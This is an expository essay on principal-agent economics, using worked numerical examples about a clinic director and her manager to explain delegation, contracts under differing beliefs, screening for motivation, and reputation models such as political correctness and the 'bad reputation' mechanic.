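The director may also let the manager try his plan because the manager may learn from the result. *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (2016), the paper that Hirsch's article summarises, models a principal and an agent who share a goal but disagree about the right policy. As in Van den Steen's work, the principal often defers to the agent to motivate him. Hirsch adds that the agent's motivation makes the result more informative, because a policy that fails despite hard work was probably wrong. The principal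 sometimes even lets the agent carry out a policy she is sure is wrong, so that its failure will persuade him.

Suppose the clinic runs for two years under the same rules as before, so the right plan succeeds with a probability equal to the agent's effort and the wrong plan always fails. Each year the agent considers only that year when choosing his effort. The director is certain that touring is the right plan, while the agent is 80 per cent sure that it is wrong.

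If she lets him stay at the station for the first year, he works at 0.8 and, she believes, is bound to fail. The right plan would have succeeded four times in five with that much work, so the failure lowers his confidence in the station from 80 to 44 per cent and raises his confidence in touring to 56 per cent. In the second year she sends him to the villages, where he works at 0.56, and she expects success with that probability.

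If she orders him to tour from the start, his effort is only 0.2. A success would convince him completely, but she sees only a 20 per cent chance of one. A failure would lower his confidence in touring only from 20 to 17 per cent, because with so little effort even the right plan would usually fail. He would then work even less in the second year. Over the two years she expects 0.53 successes, compared with 0.56 if she lets him fail first.

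| Manager's confidence in his own plan | Successes expected if he tries it first | Successes expected if he tours both years |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The surer the agent is of his own plan, the more the principal gains by letting him try it and fail. If he is only 70 per cent sure, he will work hard enough on her plan that it has a fair chance of succeeding and convincing him. At 90 per cent, he will barely try her plan, and the quickest way to change his mind is to let him fail with his own for a year.

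The director must also consider the harm a failed year may do beyond the lost success, such as an outbreak of measles. If the manager is 80 per cent sure, even a small extra harm would make the experiment a bad idea. For similar reasons, Hirsch excludes war, where the stakes are too high for experiments, financial crises, where events move too fast, and the protection of civil rights, where results are too hard to measure. He sees more scope for experiments in policing, schools and pollution control. For example, he thinks a sceptical mayor should let a new police chief try body cameras.

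Experiments of this kind also require the two sides to share a goal. Someone who opposes a change because he wants something else will not be persuaded by its success, and he may sabotage it. Hirsch discusses a possible case in the US Congress. Many people speculated that John Boehner, then Speaker of the House, let Tea Party Republicans shut down the government to show them that doing so was futile. If so, the strategy did not work, and the group became bolder. Hirsch suggests that the two sides may have had different goals, or that the strategy may simply have failed. A director would face the same ambiguity if her manager refused to give up a plan that had failed.

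A principal who profits from an agent's mistake may prefer that he not discover it. *Vague by Design* (2021) studies an employer who designs both an employee's wages and the evaluation of his work. An employee who overestimates his ability is cheaper to motivate, so the employer gives him a tough evaluation, which helps to preserve his misperception. Suppose he is 80 per cent sure that his work is good. A bad mark from a perfectly accurate examiner would prove him wrong. If the examiner also gave bad marks to half of all good work, he could blame a bad mark on the examiner and remain 67 per cent sure. Hirsch's principal, by contrast, wants the agent to discover his mistake because they will both gain from a better policy.

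### Pay as a bet

Differences in belief also affect the ordinary wage contract, where the agent cares about his pay and his effort but not about the project. Dumav, Khan and Rigotti (2021), in *Moral Hazard with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, study a principal who does not mind risk and an agent who does. If they agreed about the odds and she could watch him work, she would pay him a flat salary and bear all the risk herself. If they disagree, a flat salary is no longer the best contract even when she can watch him. Let p_P(s) and p_A(s) be the probabilities that she and he give to the result s when he does the work, w(s) his pay for that result, and u′ his marginal utility of money. The best contract satisfies

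p_P(s) = λ·p_A(s)·u′(w(s)),

where the constant λ makes the job just worth taking. She therefore pays him more for results that he thinks likelier than she does, because he values that pay more highly than she expects it to cost her. The contract is partly a bet between them.

Suppose the manager's utility is the logarithm of his pay. If the director could watch him, a flat salary of 30 would be just enough to make him take the job and tour the villages. He would give up about 18 per cent of his pay to avoid touring. He thinks the year has an 80 per cent chance of success if he tours and a 50 per cent chance if he doesn't.

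If she agrees with these figures but can't watch him, a flat salary will not get him to tour. The cheapest contract that will pays 34.3 for success and 17.6 for failure. It costs her 30.9 on average, and the extra 0.9 compensates him for the risk. This is the usual conflict between giving an agent incentives and protecting him from risk.

Suppose she thinks that touring succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. The best bet they can make with each other pays him 36.5 for success and 13.7 for failure. To him this is worth as much as a certain 30, and she expects it to cost her 27.4. The gap between the two payments is more than enough to make him tour, so she loses nothing by not being able to watch him. In this example, the conflict between incentives and risk disappears once her estimate falls below about 67 per cent. But if her estimate is right, he will earn less than he expects and bear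 a risk he would otherwise have avoided.

When the principal is more optimistic than the agent, the bet is reversed and works against incentives. *Optimal contracts when the players think differently* (2025), a later paper by the same three economists, finds that pay need not rise with performance in this case. The example below has three possible results but otherwise keeps the same set-up, and the director expects excellent years more often than the manager does.

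| Result | His estimate if he tours | His estimate if he stays | Her estimate if he tours | Pay if she shared his beliefs | Pay given her own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20% | 60% | 15% | 20 | 20 |
| Fair | 60% | 30% | 50% | 33 | 40 |
| Excellent | 20% | 10% | 35% | 33 | 19 |

To get him to tour, she has to pay him little for a poor year. She would rather promise him money for a fair year than for an excellent one, because she thinks a fair year is less likely than he does. She ends up paying him less for an excellent year than for a poor one.

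A real manager with this contract would have a strong reason to stop vaccinating in November if the year was going too well. In the model he can't do this, because he chooses only whether to tour. A manager who cared about the children might keep vaccinating anyway, but few directors would want to test that.

To write such a contract, the director must also know what the manager believes. Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, studies a principal who doesn't know the agent's beliefs and judges each contract by her worst result across the many beliefs he might plausibly hold. The agent is risk-neutral, and the principal cannot fine him. Under broad conditions, her best contract pays him a fixed sum plus a constant share of output.

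## Should a principal pick the most like-minded agent and give a free hand?

A director who cannot use bonuses can still influence what happens in the field by choosing whom to put in charge and what he may do. Holmström introduced the standard model of such limits in the 1970s and developed it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. In the model, which involves no payments, the principal names a set of permitted actions, called a delegation set, and the agent, who knows the circumstances, picks one.

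### What to allow

Suppose the clinic must order vaccine, and the district needs between 0 and 1,000 doses, with every amount equally likely. Only the manager knows how many it needs. Let s be the need and a the order, both in thousands of doses. The director's loss is (a − s)² and the manager's is (a − s − d)², so he always wants to order d more than she does, perhaps because he worries more about running out than about waste. Let d be 0.1, or 100 doses.

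If the director decides without consulting him, her best order is 500 doses, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she gives him a free hand, he orders s + d every time, and her loss is d² = 0.010. She can't avoid this loss by shipping 100 fewer doses than he orders, because he would then order 200 more than the district needs.

She can do slightly better by refusing any order above 1 − d, or 900 doses. The manager still orders s + d when the need is below 800. When it is higher, he orders 900, which is right on average for a need between 800 and 1,000. In that range her average loss is d²/3, so her total expected loss is

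(1 − 2d)·d² + 2d·(d²/3) = d² − (4/3)d³,

or 0.0087. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, credit Melumad and Shibano with the proof that no other delegation set does better here.

She could also keep the decision and ask for his advice. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this case in 1982, assuming that the agent can say anything at no cost and the principal cannot check it. If she believed exact figures, he would add 100 to them, so he can only be believed when he speaks roughly. Suppose he says "low" when the need is below some point x and "high" when it is above. She then orders the middle of the range he has indicated, x/2 or (1 + x)/2. He will keep to this code only if, at a need of exactly x, the order he wants lies halfway between those two:

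x + d = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = 1/2 − 2d = 0.3.

She orders 150 or 650 doses, and her expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. A code with more than two ranges would not work, because each range has to be 4d longer than the one below it, and three such ranges would not fit between 0 and 1.

| Manager's bias, d | She decides alone | Best advice | Free hand | Cap at 1 − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
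| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.0033 | 0.00010 | 0.000099 |
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As d shrinks, the loss from a free hand falls with the square of d, whereas the loss from advice is roughly d/3 and so falls only in proportion to d. With a bias of 10 doses (d = 0.01), the loss from advice is 33 times the loss from a free hand, because the agent can still be believed only if he reports one of seven rough ranges. The cap reduces the free-hand loss by 13 per cent at d = 0.1 but by only about 1 per cent at d = 0.01. When d reaches zero, the agent can report the exact need and the principal will believe him, so it makes no difference which of them places the order.

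Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over asking his advice unless their conflict is large relative to her uncertainty. In the example, delegating is better than asking advice for any bias below about 289 doses. Advice becomes worthless at 250, so between 250 and 289 she would still rather let him decide than decide alone. An intermediary can change this comparison. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering makes the junior's reports more informative, and for some levels of disagreement this is better for the minister than delegating.

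Delegation also requires the director not to change the agent's orders. When he orders 600 doses, she can infer that the district needs 500 and will want to cut the order. If he expects her to do so, his orders become only advice. This may be why Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A continuing relationship can help her keep her promise not to interfere. In Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational Delegation* (2004), a principal deals with a long series of agents, and a cap is still the best arrangement when the agents' biases are small.

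### The ally principle

The example supports the ally principle, which political scientists use to explain how legislatures treat government agencies. One version is that a principal should appoint the agent whose preferences are closest to her own. Another is that she should give a closer agent more discretion. Both are true of the vaccine orders. As d rises to 0.5, the principal's loss under the best cap rises and the cap falls from 1,000 doses to 500. At d = 0.5, she would do just as well placing the order herself.

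According to Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, the appointment version assumes that the agents are all fully informed, that they differ only in their preferences, and that each acts as a single person. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, note that Holmström's proof of the discretion version covers delegation sets that form an unbroken range, such as "anything up to 900", and that the result can fail when the best set has gaps.

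Evidence from American government is mixed. Jo reports that Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less when the president belonged to the other party, but Volden found no such pattern in state welfare programmes between 1935 and 1996. Researchers use party control as a stand-in because they have no good measure of what an agency wants, so neither result tests the principle directly.

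### When someone else would do better

The most obvious reason to pass over the most like-minded agent is that he may be less able than another. Suppose one candidate wants only 50 doses more than the director does, but his estimate of the need has a typical error of 100. If she gave him a free hand, her loss would be 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125, more than the 0.010 she loses with the expert who wants 100 extra. With a candidate who agreed with her perfectly but had a typical error of 150, her loss would be 0.0225. So even perfect agreement may not make up for poor judgement. Agreement still matters, because her loss with the expert would be zero if he had no bias.

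A biased agent can serve the principal better if he knows less. Suppose a manager with the usual bias of 100 knows only which quarter of the range the need falls in, and the director permits orders of 125, 375, 625 or 875. If the need is in the lowest quarter, he expects it to be 125 and would like to order 225. That is closer to 125 than to 375, so he orders 125, as she would with the same information. The same holds in the other quarters. Her loss is (1/4)²/12, or 0.0052, compared with 0.0087 for the expert under the best cap. An expert offered the same four orders would often choose the next order up when the need was near the top of a quarter.

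In a later version of their paper, Anesi and Seidmann (2011) prove that when there are four or more possible states, some such amateur is better than the expert at every intermediate level of bias. They suggest that a defence lawyer who must report intended perjury may avoid asking her client very detailed questions for a similar reason. In the example, the expert is better than the manager who knows only the quarter once the bias falls below about 76 doses, so the result is not an argument against perfect alignment.

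Jo's own exception concerns agencies in which a subordinate acts first and a boss can overrule him only with some trouble. Suppose a career officer wants to order 100 more doses than the director does, and the head of the office will not bother to change an order unless it is more than 40 doses away from what he wants. If the head agrees exactly with the director, the officer orders 40 doses too many and the head lets the order stand. If the head wants 40 fewer doses than the director does, the officer orders exactly the number she wants. The director should therefore choose a head who wants fewer doses than she does, even when one who shares her views is available. This is only because she can't replace the officer. If both men shared her views, she would get the right order without any balancing.

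### An agent who has to find out

So far the agent has known the facts from the start. If he has to find them out himself, discretion encourages him to do so, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, but even a like-minded agent may do too little research. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal and agent who want the same result but start with different opinions.

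Suppose the director is 70 per cent sure that touring the villages is the right plan. The right plan is worth 1 to both her and the manager, and the wrong plan is worth nothing. The manager can find out which plan is right, but the research is a burden of 0.35 to him. If he is also 70 per cent sure of touring, research improves his chance of being right by 0.3, so he skips it and tours. If he is 60 per cent sure, it improves his chance by 0.4, so he does the research and always chooses correctly. When research is all or nothing, a completely undecided manager is at least as good for the director as anyone else.

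In the paper's main model, the agent also decides which mistakes to guard against. His burden is a constant λ times the amount by which research reduces his uncertainty, measured by entropy. A manager who leans towards touring takes more care not to reject touring wrongly, and less care not to choose it wrongly. The director shares that priority to some extent, so she no longer wants a manager with no opinion. If she gives touring a probability p, her best choice is a manager who gives it

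√p / (√p + √(1 − p)).

For p = 0.7 this is about 0.60, and for p = 0.9 it is 0.75. He should lean the same way as she does, but less strongly. The formula doesn't depend on λ, although λ affects how much she gains. With λ = 0.72 and p = 0.7, she expects either a like-minded or an undecided manager to be right 80 per cent of the time, and the best manager 82 per cent. Someone who leans clearly the other way may be worse than a manager who does no research at all.

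A small difference in preferences can have a similar effect. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) models an agent who puts effort into an investigation that may or may not reveal the state. If it fails, he takes the action that looks best to him without further information. An unbiased manager would then order 500 doses. The director could make him work harder by banning orders close to 500, but she would also be worse off whenever his research failed. If the manager has a bias of 40, he would fall back on 540 while she would still prefer 500, so she can ban 540 to make him work harder and still permit 500.

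With Ball and Gao's example cost function, the best bias never exceeds about 0.045, or 45 doses. At a cost level where bias is especially useful, the principal gains roughly 0.0007 from it, about as much as she would gain from removing a bias of 0.027 from an agent who already knows the state. That gain is tiny compared with the 0.083 she loses by deciding alone.

Both results are reasons not to pick an agent who agrees perfectly with the principal about what to do, or about the odds. They don't apply to an agent who has the same beliefs and payoff as the principal, because that agent would do exactly the research she wanted.

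### When the principal can't shut the other side out

The ally principle also assumes that the principal controls the appointment. Suppose the charity and the health ministry jointly decide each year which of two local organisations will run a vaccination programme. One organisation, like the director, wants to spend the whole budget on vaccination, while its rival wants to spend it all on the hospital. By choosing whom to support, the director can set the rival's chance of running the programme anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. Running the programme also brings prestige, which each organisation values half as much as getting its best budget instead of its worst.

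If the director always supports her ally, the rival is in charge three years in ten and the hospital gets 30 per cent of the money on average. Alternatively, she can support her ally until the rival first takes charge, then offer the rival her full support from the next year on, as long as it never gives the hospital more than 26 per cent. If the rival refuses, she will support her ally for good. When next year's results count for 90 per cent as much as this year's, the rival is just willing to accept. The rival then runs the programme seven years in ten, but the hospital's average share falls to 18 per cent.

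She has no reason to make the offer sooner, because the rival has no concession to give until it is in charge. She also doesn't need to reward her ally for behaving well, since the ally wants what she wants. If she could exclude the rival, she would, and the hospital would get nothing. The example therefore doesn't weaken the case for a perfect ally. It shows only that always supporting the more like-minded agent can be a mistake when the other will sometimes win anyway. If the more like-minded agent also disagreed with her a little, the rival might be useful, because the fear of losing its concessions could keep the more like-minded agent in line.

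Weimar Germany offers a possible parallel. The centre parties kept the nationalist DNVP out of government until 1924, when they needed its votes for the Dawes Plan on war reparations. The DNVP then joined a coalition and implicitly accepted the constitution it had rejected, but its moderation was over by the end of the decade.

### When a closer agent gets less freedom

The discretion version of the principle fails more easily. Suppose the district is equally likely to need 0, 500 or 1,000 doses. If the director permits only those three orders, a manager who wants 100 extra will always choose the right one, because the next order up is much too large for him. She has to forbid all other orders, or he would pick 100, 600 and 1,100. Anesi and Seidmann prove that with T equally spaced states, the principal loses nothing if the bias is at most 1/(2(T − 1)), which is 250 doses here. They compare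 the ban on intermediate choices to a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who are unsure about a murder charge may want to compromise on manslaughter, but the judge tells them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

Once the manager's bias exceeds 250 doses, the director can no longer get exactly what she wants. The best set of orders for her to allow is about 33, 567 and 1,033 doses if the bias is 300, and 100, 700 and 1,100 if it is 400. The more biased manager still has three choices, all of them larger, and his orders vary slightly more. Yet the director's loss rises from 0.002 to 0.02, so she should still appoint the less biased manager. With finitely many states, she therefore has no reason to avoid a perfect ally or pass over the most like-minded candidate, although a more like-minded agent need not get more freedom.

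A principal may also give an agent discretion to avoid a veto, rather than to use the agent's knowledge. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who wants to push a decision in one direction and an agent who can reject everything on offer. For example, a president choosing a judge may not know how far the Senate will go. Offering a range of choices reduces the risk of rejection, but the closer the Senate's views are likely to be to his, the narrower the range he needs to offer. More agreement therefore leads to less discretion here, though again this is no reason to prefer a more distant agent.

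Even an agent who agrees with the principal about the right action in every situation should not always have a free hand. In Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon's *Delegation with Endogenous States* (2024), a manager opens a new branch, works to attract customers, and then decides how many staff to hire. He and the chief executive agree on the right number of staff for any number of customers. But the chief executive also gains from having more customers, while the manager alone bears the effort of finding them. She therefore sets a minimum number of staff, so that he has to work hard to avoid having a large branch with few customers.

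The right limit on the agent's choices depends on what his effort does. If careful work makes the situation more predictable, the principal should rule out both very high and very low choices. If hard work leads to bold projects that may turn out very well or very badly, she should rule out middling budgets, which suit the safe projects of an agent who hasn't tried. Without hidden effort, the principal in Gerardi and colleagues' model would give the agent complete discretion. That conclusion also depends on their shared beliefs about the facts. A principal may share all of an agent's aims and still not trust him completely, and Herrmann and colleagues require complete trust for leaving him every decision.

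## How can a principal tell who shares the goal?

A director who wants a like-minded manager learns little from asking candidates whether they care about the clinic, since anyone who wants the job can say yes. A candidate who does care may even have a good reason to hide it.

### The gain from seeming indifferent

In the standard model of motivated agents, the best bonus is half of V − m, where V is the value of success to the principal and m is its value to the agent. The bonus therefore falls as the agent's motivation rises. The principal must know m to set it, and Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone's type is "perfectly observable". The example here extends their model by dropping that assumption. Success is worth 0.4 to both the director and the manager. If the director knows this, she pays him no bonus. If he convinces her that he cares only about money (m = 0), she pays him 0.2.

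| What the director believes | Bonus | Effort | Manager's payoff | Director's payoff | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is devoted (true) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| He is indifferent (false) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The agent gains 0.10 from the pretence and the principal loses 0.04. Their joint surplus rises close to the first-best level of 0.32 because the agent works harder.

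A director who foresees this can't solve it by letting candidates choose between two contracts. Suppose she offers either the bonus of 0.2 or an extra salary of 0.10, which is just enough for a devoted manager to give up the bonus. An indifferent manager values the bonus at only 0.02, so he will also take the salary, and then he will do no work. A devoted manager values any bonus more than an indifferent one does because he earns it more often. Any salary high enough for him to give up the bonus is therefore high enough for an indifferent manager too.

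The principal does best by offering everyone the same bonus, set as if every candidate had average devotion. If half the candidates have m = 0.4 and half have m = 0, the average is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.1. She then expects a payoff of 0.09, compared with 0.10 if she knew each candidate's m and 0.08 if she believed everyone who claimed to be indifferent. The devoted manager still earns more than if she knew his m (0.125 instead of 0.08), while the indifferent one earns less (0.005 instead of 0.02).

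### Low pay as a test

A director may do better to screen candidates by committing to a low salary. Someone who values the clinic's work will accept less money than someone who doesn't, so most applicants should be people who value it. Handy and Katz used this argument in *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations* (1998) to explain why non-profit organisations pay their managers less than corporations do. In their model, the employer can test a candidate's ability but not his motivation. According to *The Moral High Ground* (2007), an article on the pay of executive directors at Canadian non-profits, Handy and Katz thought the method would work if the organisation combined low wages with fringe benefits specific to that institution.

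Delfgaauw and Dur (2002) point out in *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation* that the most devoted candidate may never see the advertisement. Offering only the lowest salary that candidate would accept is therefore risky, because the post may stay empty. For example, a clinic might have one devoted and one ordinary candidate for manager, each with a 50% chance of seeing the advertisement. The devoted candidate is worth $66,000 a year to the clinic and would work for $34,000. The ordinary candidate is worth $54,000 and wants $40,000.

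If the director advertises a salary of 34, only the devoted candidate might apply, and the director's expected gain is half of 32, or 16. A salary of 40 makes her more likely to fill the post, but her expected gain is only 15 because she has to choose at random when both candidates apply. If she could recognise devotion at the interview, she would always choose the devoted candidate when both applied, and her expected gain at 40 would be 16.5. So she should offer 40 if she can tell the two apart and 34 if she can't. If the devoted candidate were certain to see the advertisement, as Handy and Katz in effect assume, 34 would be better in either case.

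Applying for a job also takes time and trouble, which can leave the director with no applicants at all. If she didn't advertise a salary, she would wait to see who applied and then offer no more than the least keen of the likely applicants would accept. That person could therefore expect nothing to make up for the trouble of applying, and wouldn't apply. The next least keen person would then be in the same position, and so on up to the most devoted. In George Akerlof's account of the market for used cars, bad cars drive out good ones, whereas here the more motivated candidates drop out because the less motivated ones have withdrawn.

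To prevent this, Delfgaauw and Dur recommend that the employer commit to a minimum salary. A maximum, which Handy and Katz's argument supports, does not attract applicants who fear a poor offer. Candidates also hide their devotion when the offer depends on how devoted they seem, but once the salary is fixed in advance, those who can prove their devotion will do so because it improves their chance of getting the job.

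### When ability is hidden too

A person who applies for a badly paid job may love the work, or he may be unable to get anything better. An employer who cannot test ability cannot tell which is true from his willingness to accept low pay. Barigozzi, Burani and Raggi (2014), in *The Lemons Problem in a Labor Market with Intrinsic Motivation*, study an employer who must offer everyone the same wage and knows neither applicants' ability nor their motivation. A candidate accepts if the wage plus the value he places on the work itself is at least what he could earn elsewhere.

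If ability and motivation are unrelated, a higher wage attracts abler but less motivated people. The result can be very different if abler people also tend to be more motivated. The table shows three equally common kinds of candidate, each of whom could earn elsewhere exactly what they are worth to the clinic. Vocation rises steeply with ability in one district and only gently in the other.

| Candidate | Worth to the clinic, and pay elsewhere | Value of vocation, steep district | Lowest salary accepted there | Value of vocation, gentle district | Lowest salary accepted there |
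|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 60 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| Middling | 50 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 45 |
| Weak | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In the steep district, a salary of 30 attracts only able and devoted candidates. Raising it to 40 attracts everyone, so average ability and average devotion both fall. In the gentle district, a salary of 40 attracts only weak and indifferent candidates, and raising it to 50 improves both averages. A director who doesn't know which district she is in can't tell whether low pay would select the best people or the worst. Barigozzi and colleagues use the two cases to reconcile conflicting evidence. After the salaries of members of the European Parliament were made equal, members whose pay rose were less likely to have attended highly ranked universities. In a Mexican recruitment experiment, however, higher pay attracted applicants who were better in both ability and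 devotion.

An employer who can observe how much people work has another way to sort them. In *Bidimensional Screening with Intrinsically Motivated Workers*, Barigozzi and Burani describe hospitals that offer nurses a choice of hours, each with its own total salary. For example, two nurses may be equally able, but one devoted and the other indifferent. If h is weekly hours divided by 40, each nurse produces 100h for the hospital (again in thousands of dollars a year). Working is a burden of 50h² to both, but the devoted nurse also gets 40h of satisfaction from it. The hospital thinks a nurse is equally likely to be either kind.

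| Nurse | Contract if the hospital knows her motivation | Contract if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Devoted | 56 hours for 42 | 56 hours for 66 |
| Indifferent | 40 hours for 50 | 24 hours for 18 |

If the hospital offered the first pair of contracts without knowing which nurse was which, the devoted nurse would take the indifferent nurse's, which offers more money for less work. The second pair prevents this by cutting the indifferent nurse's hours and pay until the devoted nurse, who enjoys the work, no longer wants that contract. The devoted nurse now earns more than the indifferent one, whereas under the first pair she earned less. These contracts work because the hospital can count hours. The clinic's director could not use similar ones because she could not see her manager's effort.

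The sorting becomes harder when the nurses' ability is hidden as well. A devoted nurse who finds the work 40 per cent more tiring should work 40 hours, the same as an able nurse who is indifferent to it. The hospital can't tell them apart by their hours, so it has to give both the same contract. Barigozzi and Burani find that this happens whenever the differences in ability and in motivation have roughly equal effects. When one difference has a clearly larger effect, a menu of hours and pay can separate all four combinations of high and low ability and motivation, and the employer prefers to separate them whenever feasible. Competition between employers can also partly sort workers. Burani and Barigozzi (2014), in *Competition and Screening with Skilled and Motivated Workers*, study a profit-oriented firm and a mission-oriented one that compete for workers. When neither can employ every type,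 all the motivated workers go to the mission-oriented firm, whatever their ability.

### Advice from a manager who might be biased

The director can judge the aims of someone she has hired by the advice he gives. But if he knows she is doing this, he may give worse advice, even when he wants exactly what she wants. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is wrong, only so that he will listen to her later.

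Morris's model has two decisions and applies easily to the clinic. Each year the director decides what share of a reserve fund, from 0 to 1, to spend on hospital equipment. The right share is 1 if the hospital needs the equipment and 0 if it doesn't. The two cases are equally likely, and the loss is the square of the difference between the share she chooses and the right one. The manager inspects the hospital and is right three times in four, but he can't prove what he saw. The director learns whether the equipment was needed only after she has made her decision. An honest manager has the same payoff as the director, while a biased one always wants her to spend as much as possible. She thinks he is equally likely to be either.

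In the second year the manager no longer has a reputation to protect, so an honest manager reports what he found and a biased one says the hospital needs the equipment regardless. If the director is certain that the manager is honest, she spends 0.75 of the fund when he says "needed". If she still thinks the two kinds are equally likely, she spends only 0.58. An honest manager wants her to trust him because his true reports will then have more effect.

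If an honest manager would also tell the truth in the first year, a biased one who cares about both years equally will say "needed" every time. A report of "not needed" therefore proves that the manager is honest. A report of "needed" lowers the director's confidence that he is honest, even if it turns out to be correct, because an honest manager recognises a real need only three times in four, while a biased one always reports it. That confidence falls from 50 to 43 per cent if the report was right, and to 20 per cent if it was wrong.

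When an honest manager finds that the hospital needs equipment, lying raises this year's expected loss from 0.22 to 0.44. It also makes the director trust him completely, which reduces next year's expected loss by about 0.019. He will therefore lie if next year's decision matters more than about 12 times as much as this year's. For example, he might keep quiet about a broken steriliser so that she will believe him when the hospital needs an operating theatre. Morris remarks that reputation does its harm exactly when the current decision matters relatively little.

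Morris proves that if the next decision is important enough, the first report will contain no information at all. Honest managers say "not needed" to distinguish themselves from biased ones. The more often they do this, the more a report of "needed" marks a manager as biased, and the less weight the director gives it. A biased manager then gains little by saying "needed", so he starts to say "not needed" too. An honest manager also does less immediate harm by lying, because the director takes little notice of what he says. Once every manager says the same thing, the director learns nothing from the report about the hospital or the manager.

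The director may doubt the manager's advice even if she believes he shares her goals. Morris notes that the model works the same way if the suspect adviser shares the decision maker's preferences but is already convinced of the answer. A manager who wants only what is best for patients may still hold back if he fears the director will take him for someone who thinks every hospital needs more equipment.

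### What protects honest advice

Morris's result depends on the director suspecting bias in only one direction. If the director thinks a manager is as likely to be biased against equipment as in favour of it, neither report looks more suspicious, and an honest manager can tell the truth. With more than two possible reports, however, honest managers may make reports closer to the middle to avoid suspicion of either bias.

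The evidence must also be uncertain and impossible to check. If the manager's inspections were never wrong, the director could treat any mistake as proof of bias, so the manager could safely report a real need. He could also report it safely if he could prove afterwards what he saw, for example with photographs of the broken steriliser. Morris adds that an adviser who dislikes lying in itself is easier to distinguish from a biased one, because he has a reason to tell the truth even when nobody will believe him.

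The director could also reward accurate advice, or commit in advance to a fixed response to each report. Morris excludes both possibilities from the model but says that a decision maker who could make such commitments generally would. More simply, she could have someone else make next year's decision without knowing what the manager said this year. The honest manager would then have nothing to gain by lying, but the charity would lose the benefits of reputation, which sometimes restrains a biased manager and helps the director learn which kind of manager she has. The gain can be larger or smaller than the loss. A longer relationship does not always help either, since Morris finds cases with an endless series of decisions in which even an extremely patient honest adviser conveys nothing.

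### The honest mechanic

The director in Morris's model keeps listening to the manager, even if she learns little from him. Doubt about an agent's goals does more damage when people can refuse to deal with him at all. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with a car mechanic whose concern for his reputation destroys his business.

In a version with simple numbers, each customer comes once, with a car that is equally likely to need a new engine or only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the customer a payoff of 1 and the wrong one a payoff of -3. An honest mechanic gets the same payoff as each customer he serves, while a crooked one always replaces the engine. Customers know which repairs the mechanic has done but not whether the cars needed them. At the start, they think there is a 10 per cent chance that he is crooked.

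A customer expects to gain 1 from hiring an honest mechanic, who does the right repair, and to lose 1 from hiring a crooked one, who does the right repair only half the time. She will therefore hire a mechanic only if she thinks he is at least as likely to be honest as crooked. A tune-up proves a mechanic is honest, because a crooked one never does them, and a mechanic who has done one will never lack customers. Each engine he replaces doubles the odds that he is crooked. If the chance that he is crooked starts at 10 per cent, it rises to 18 per cent after one replacement, 31 after two, 47 after three and 64 after four. Nobody will hire him after the fourth.

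Suppose an honest mechanic has happened to replace three engines in a row, and the fourth car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gets 1 and loses his business. If he does a tune-up, he gets −3, because he shares the customer's loss, but he permanently convinces customers that he is honest. He will do the useless tune-up if his future business is worth more than 4 to him.

The fourth customer can work out that, whatever her car needs, an honest mechanic will give it a tune-up and a crooked one will give it a new engine. She expects to lose 1 with either, so she stays away. This means that three replacements are enough to ruin the mechanic. The third customer is then in the position that the fourth was in, so she stays away too, and the same reasoning applies to the second and then the first. Nobody ever hires the mechanic, although customers start out 90 per cent sure that he is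 honest.

The mechanic would do better if he cared less about the future. If his future business were worth less than 4 to him, he would repair every car correctly, customers would know it, and he would be ruined only if the first four cars all needed new engines, a 1-in-16 chance. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, classes this model and Morris's as models of "bad reputation", in which the wish to look good encourages the wrong kind of effort.

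In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) identify the features that produce this result in a wider class of games. The customers, who consider only the short term, must be free to stay away, and any action by the mechanic that would attract them must carry some risk of making him look bad. Customers hire a mechanic only if he is willing to replace engines that need it, but replacing engines is also what a crooked mechanic does.

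If customers could find out afterwards whether a repair had been necessary, the problem would disappear. Honest and crooked mechanics are equally likely to replace an engine that needs it, so a justified replacement would not count against anyone. It would also help if customers believed that some mechanics would do the right repair even if it lost them their business, but in this example the fourth customer would have to believe there was at least a 50% chance that her mechanic was one of them.

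*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines a version of the mechanic's problem in which customers see only his recent record. It finds that no record length gives customers useful information without also tempting him to do useless tune-ups. If the record is long, the market still collapses, partly because when customers stay away, the gap in his record puts off the next ones. If it is short, he has no reason to do useless tune-ups, but only because customers never learn enough to change their decisions.

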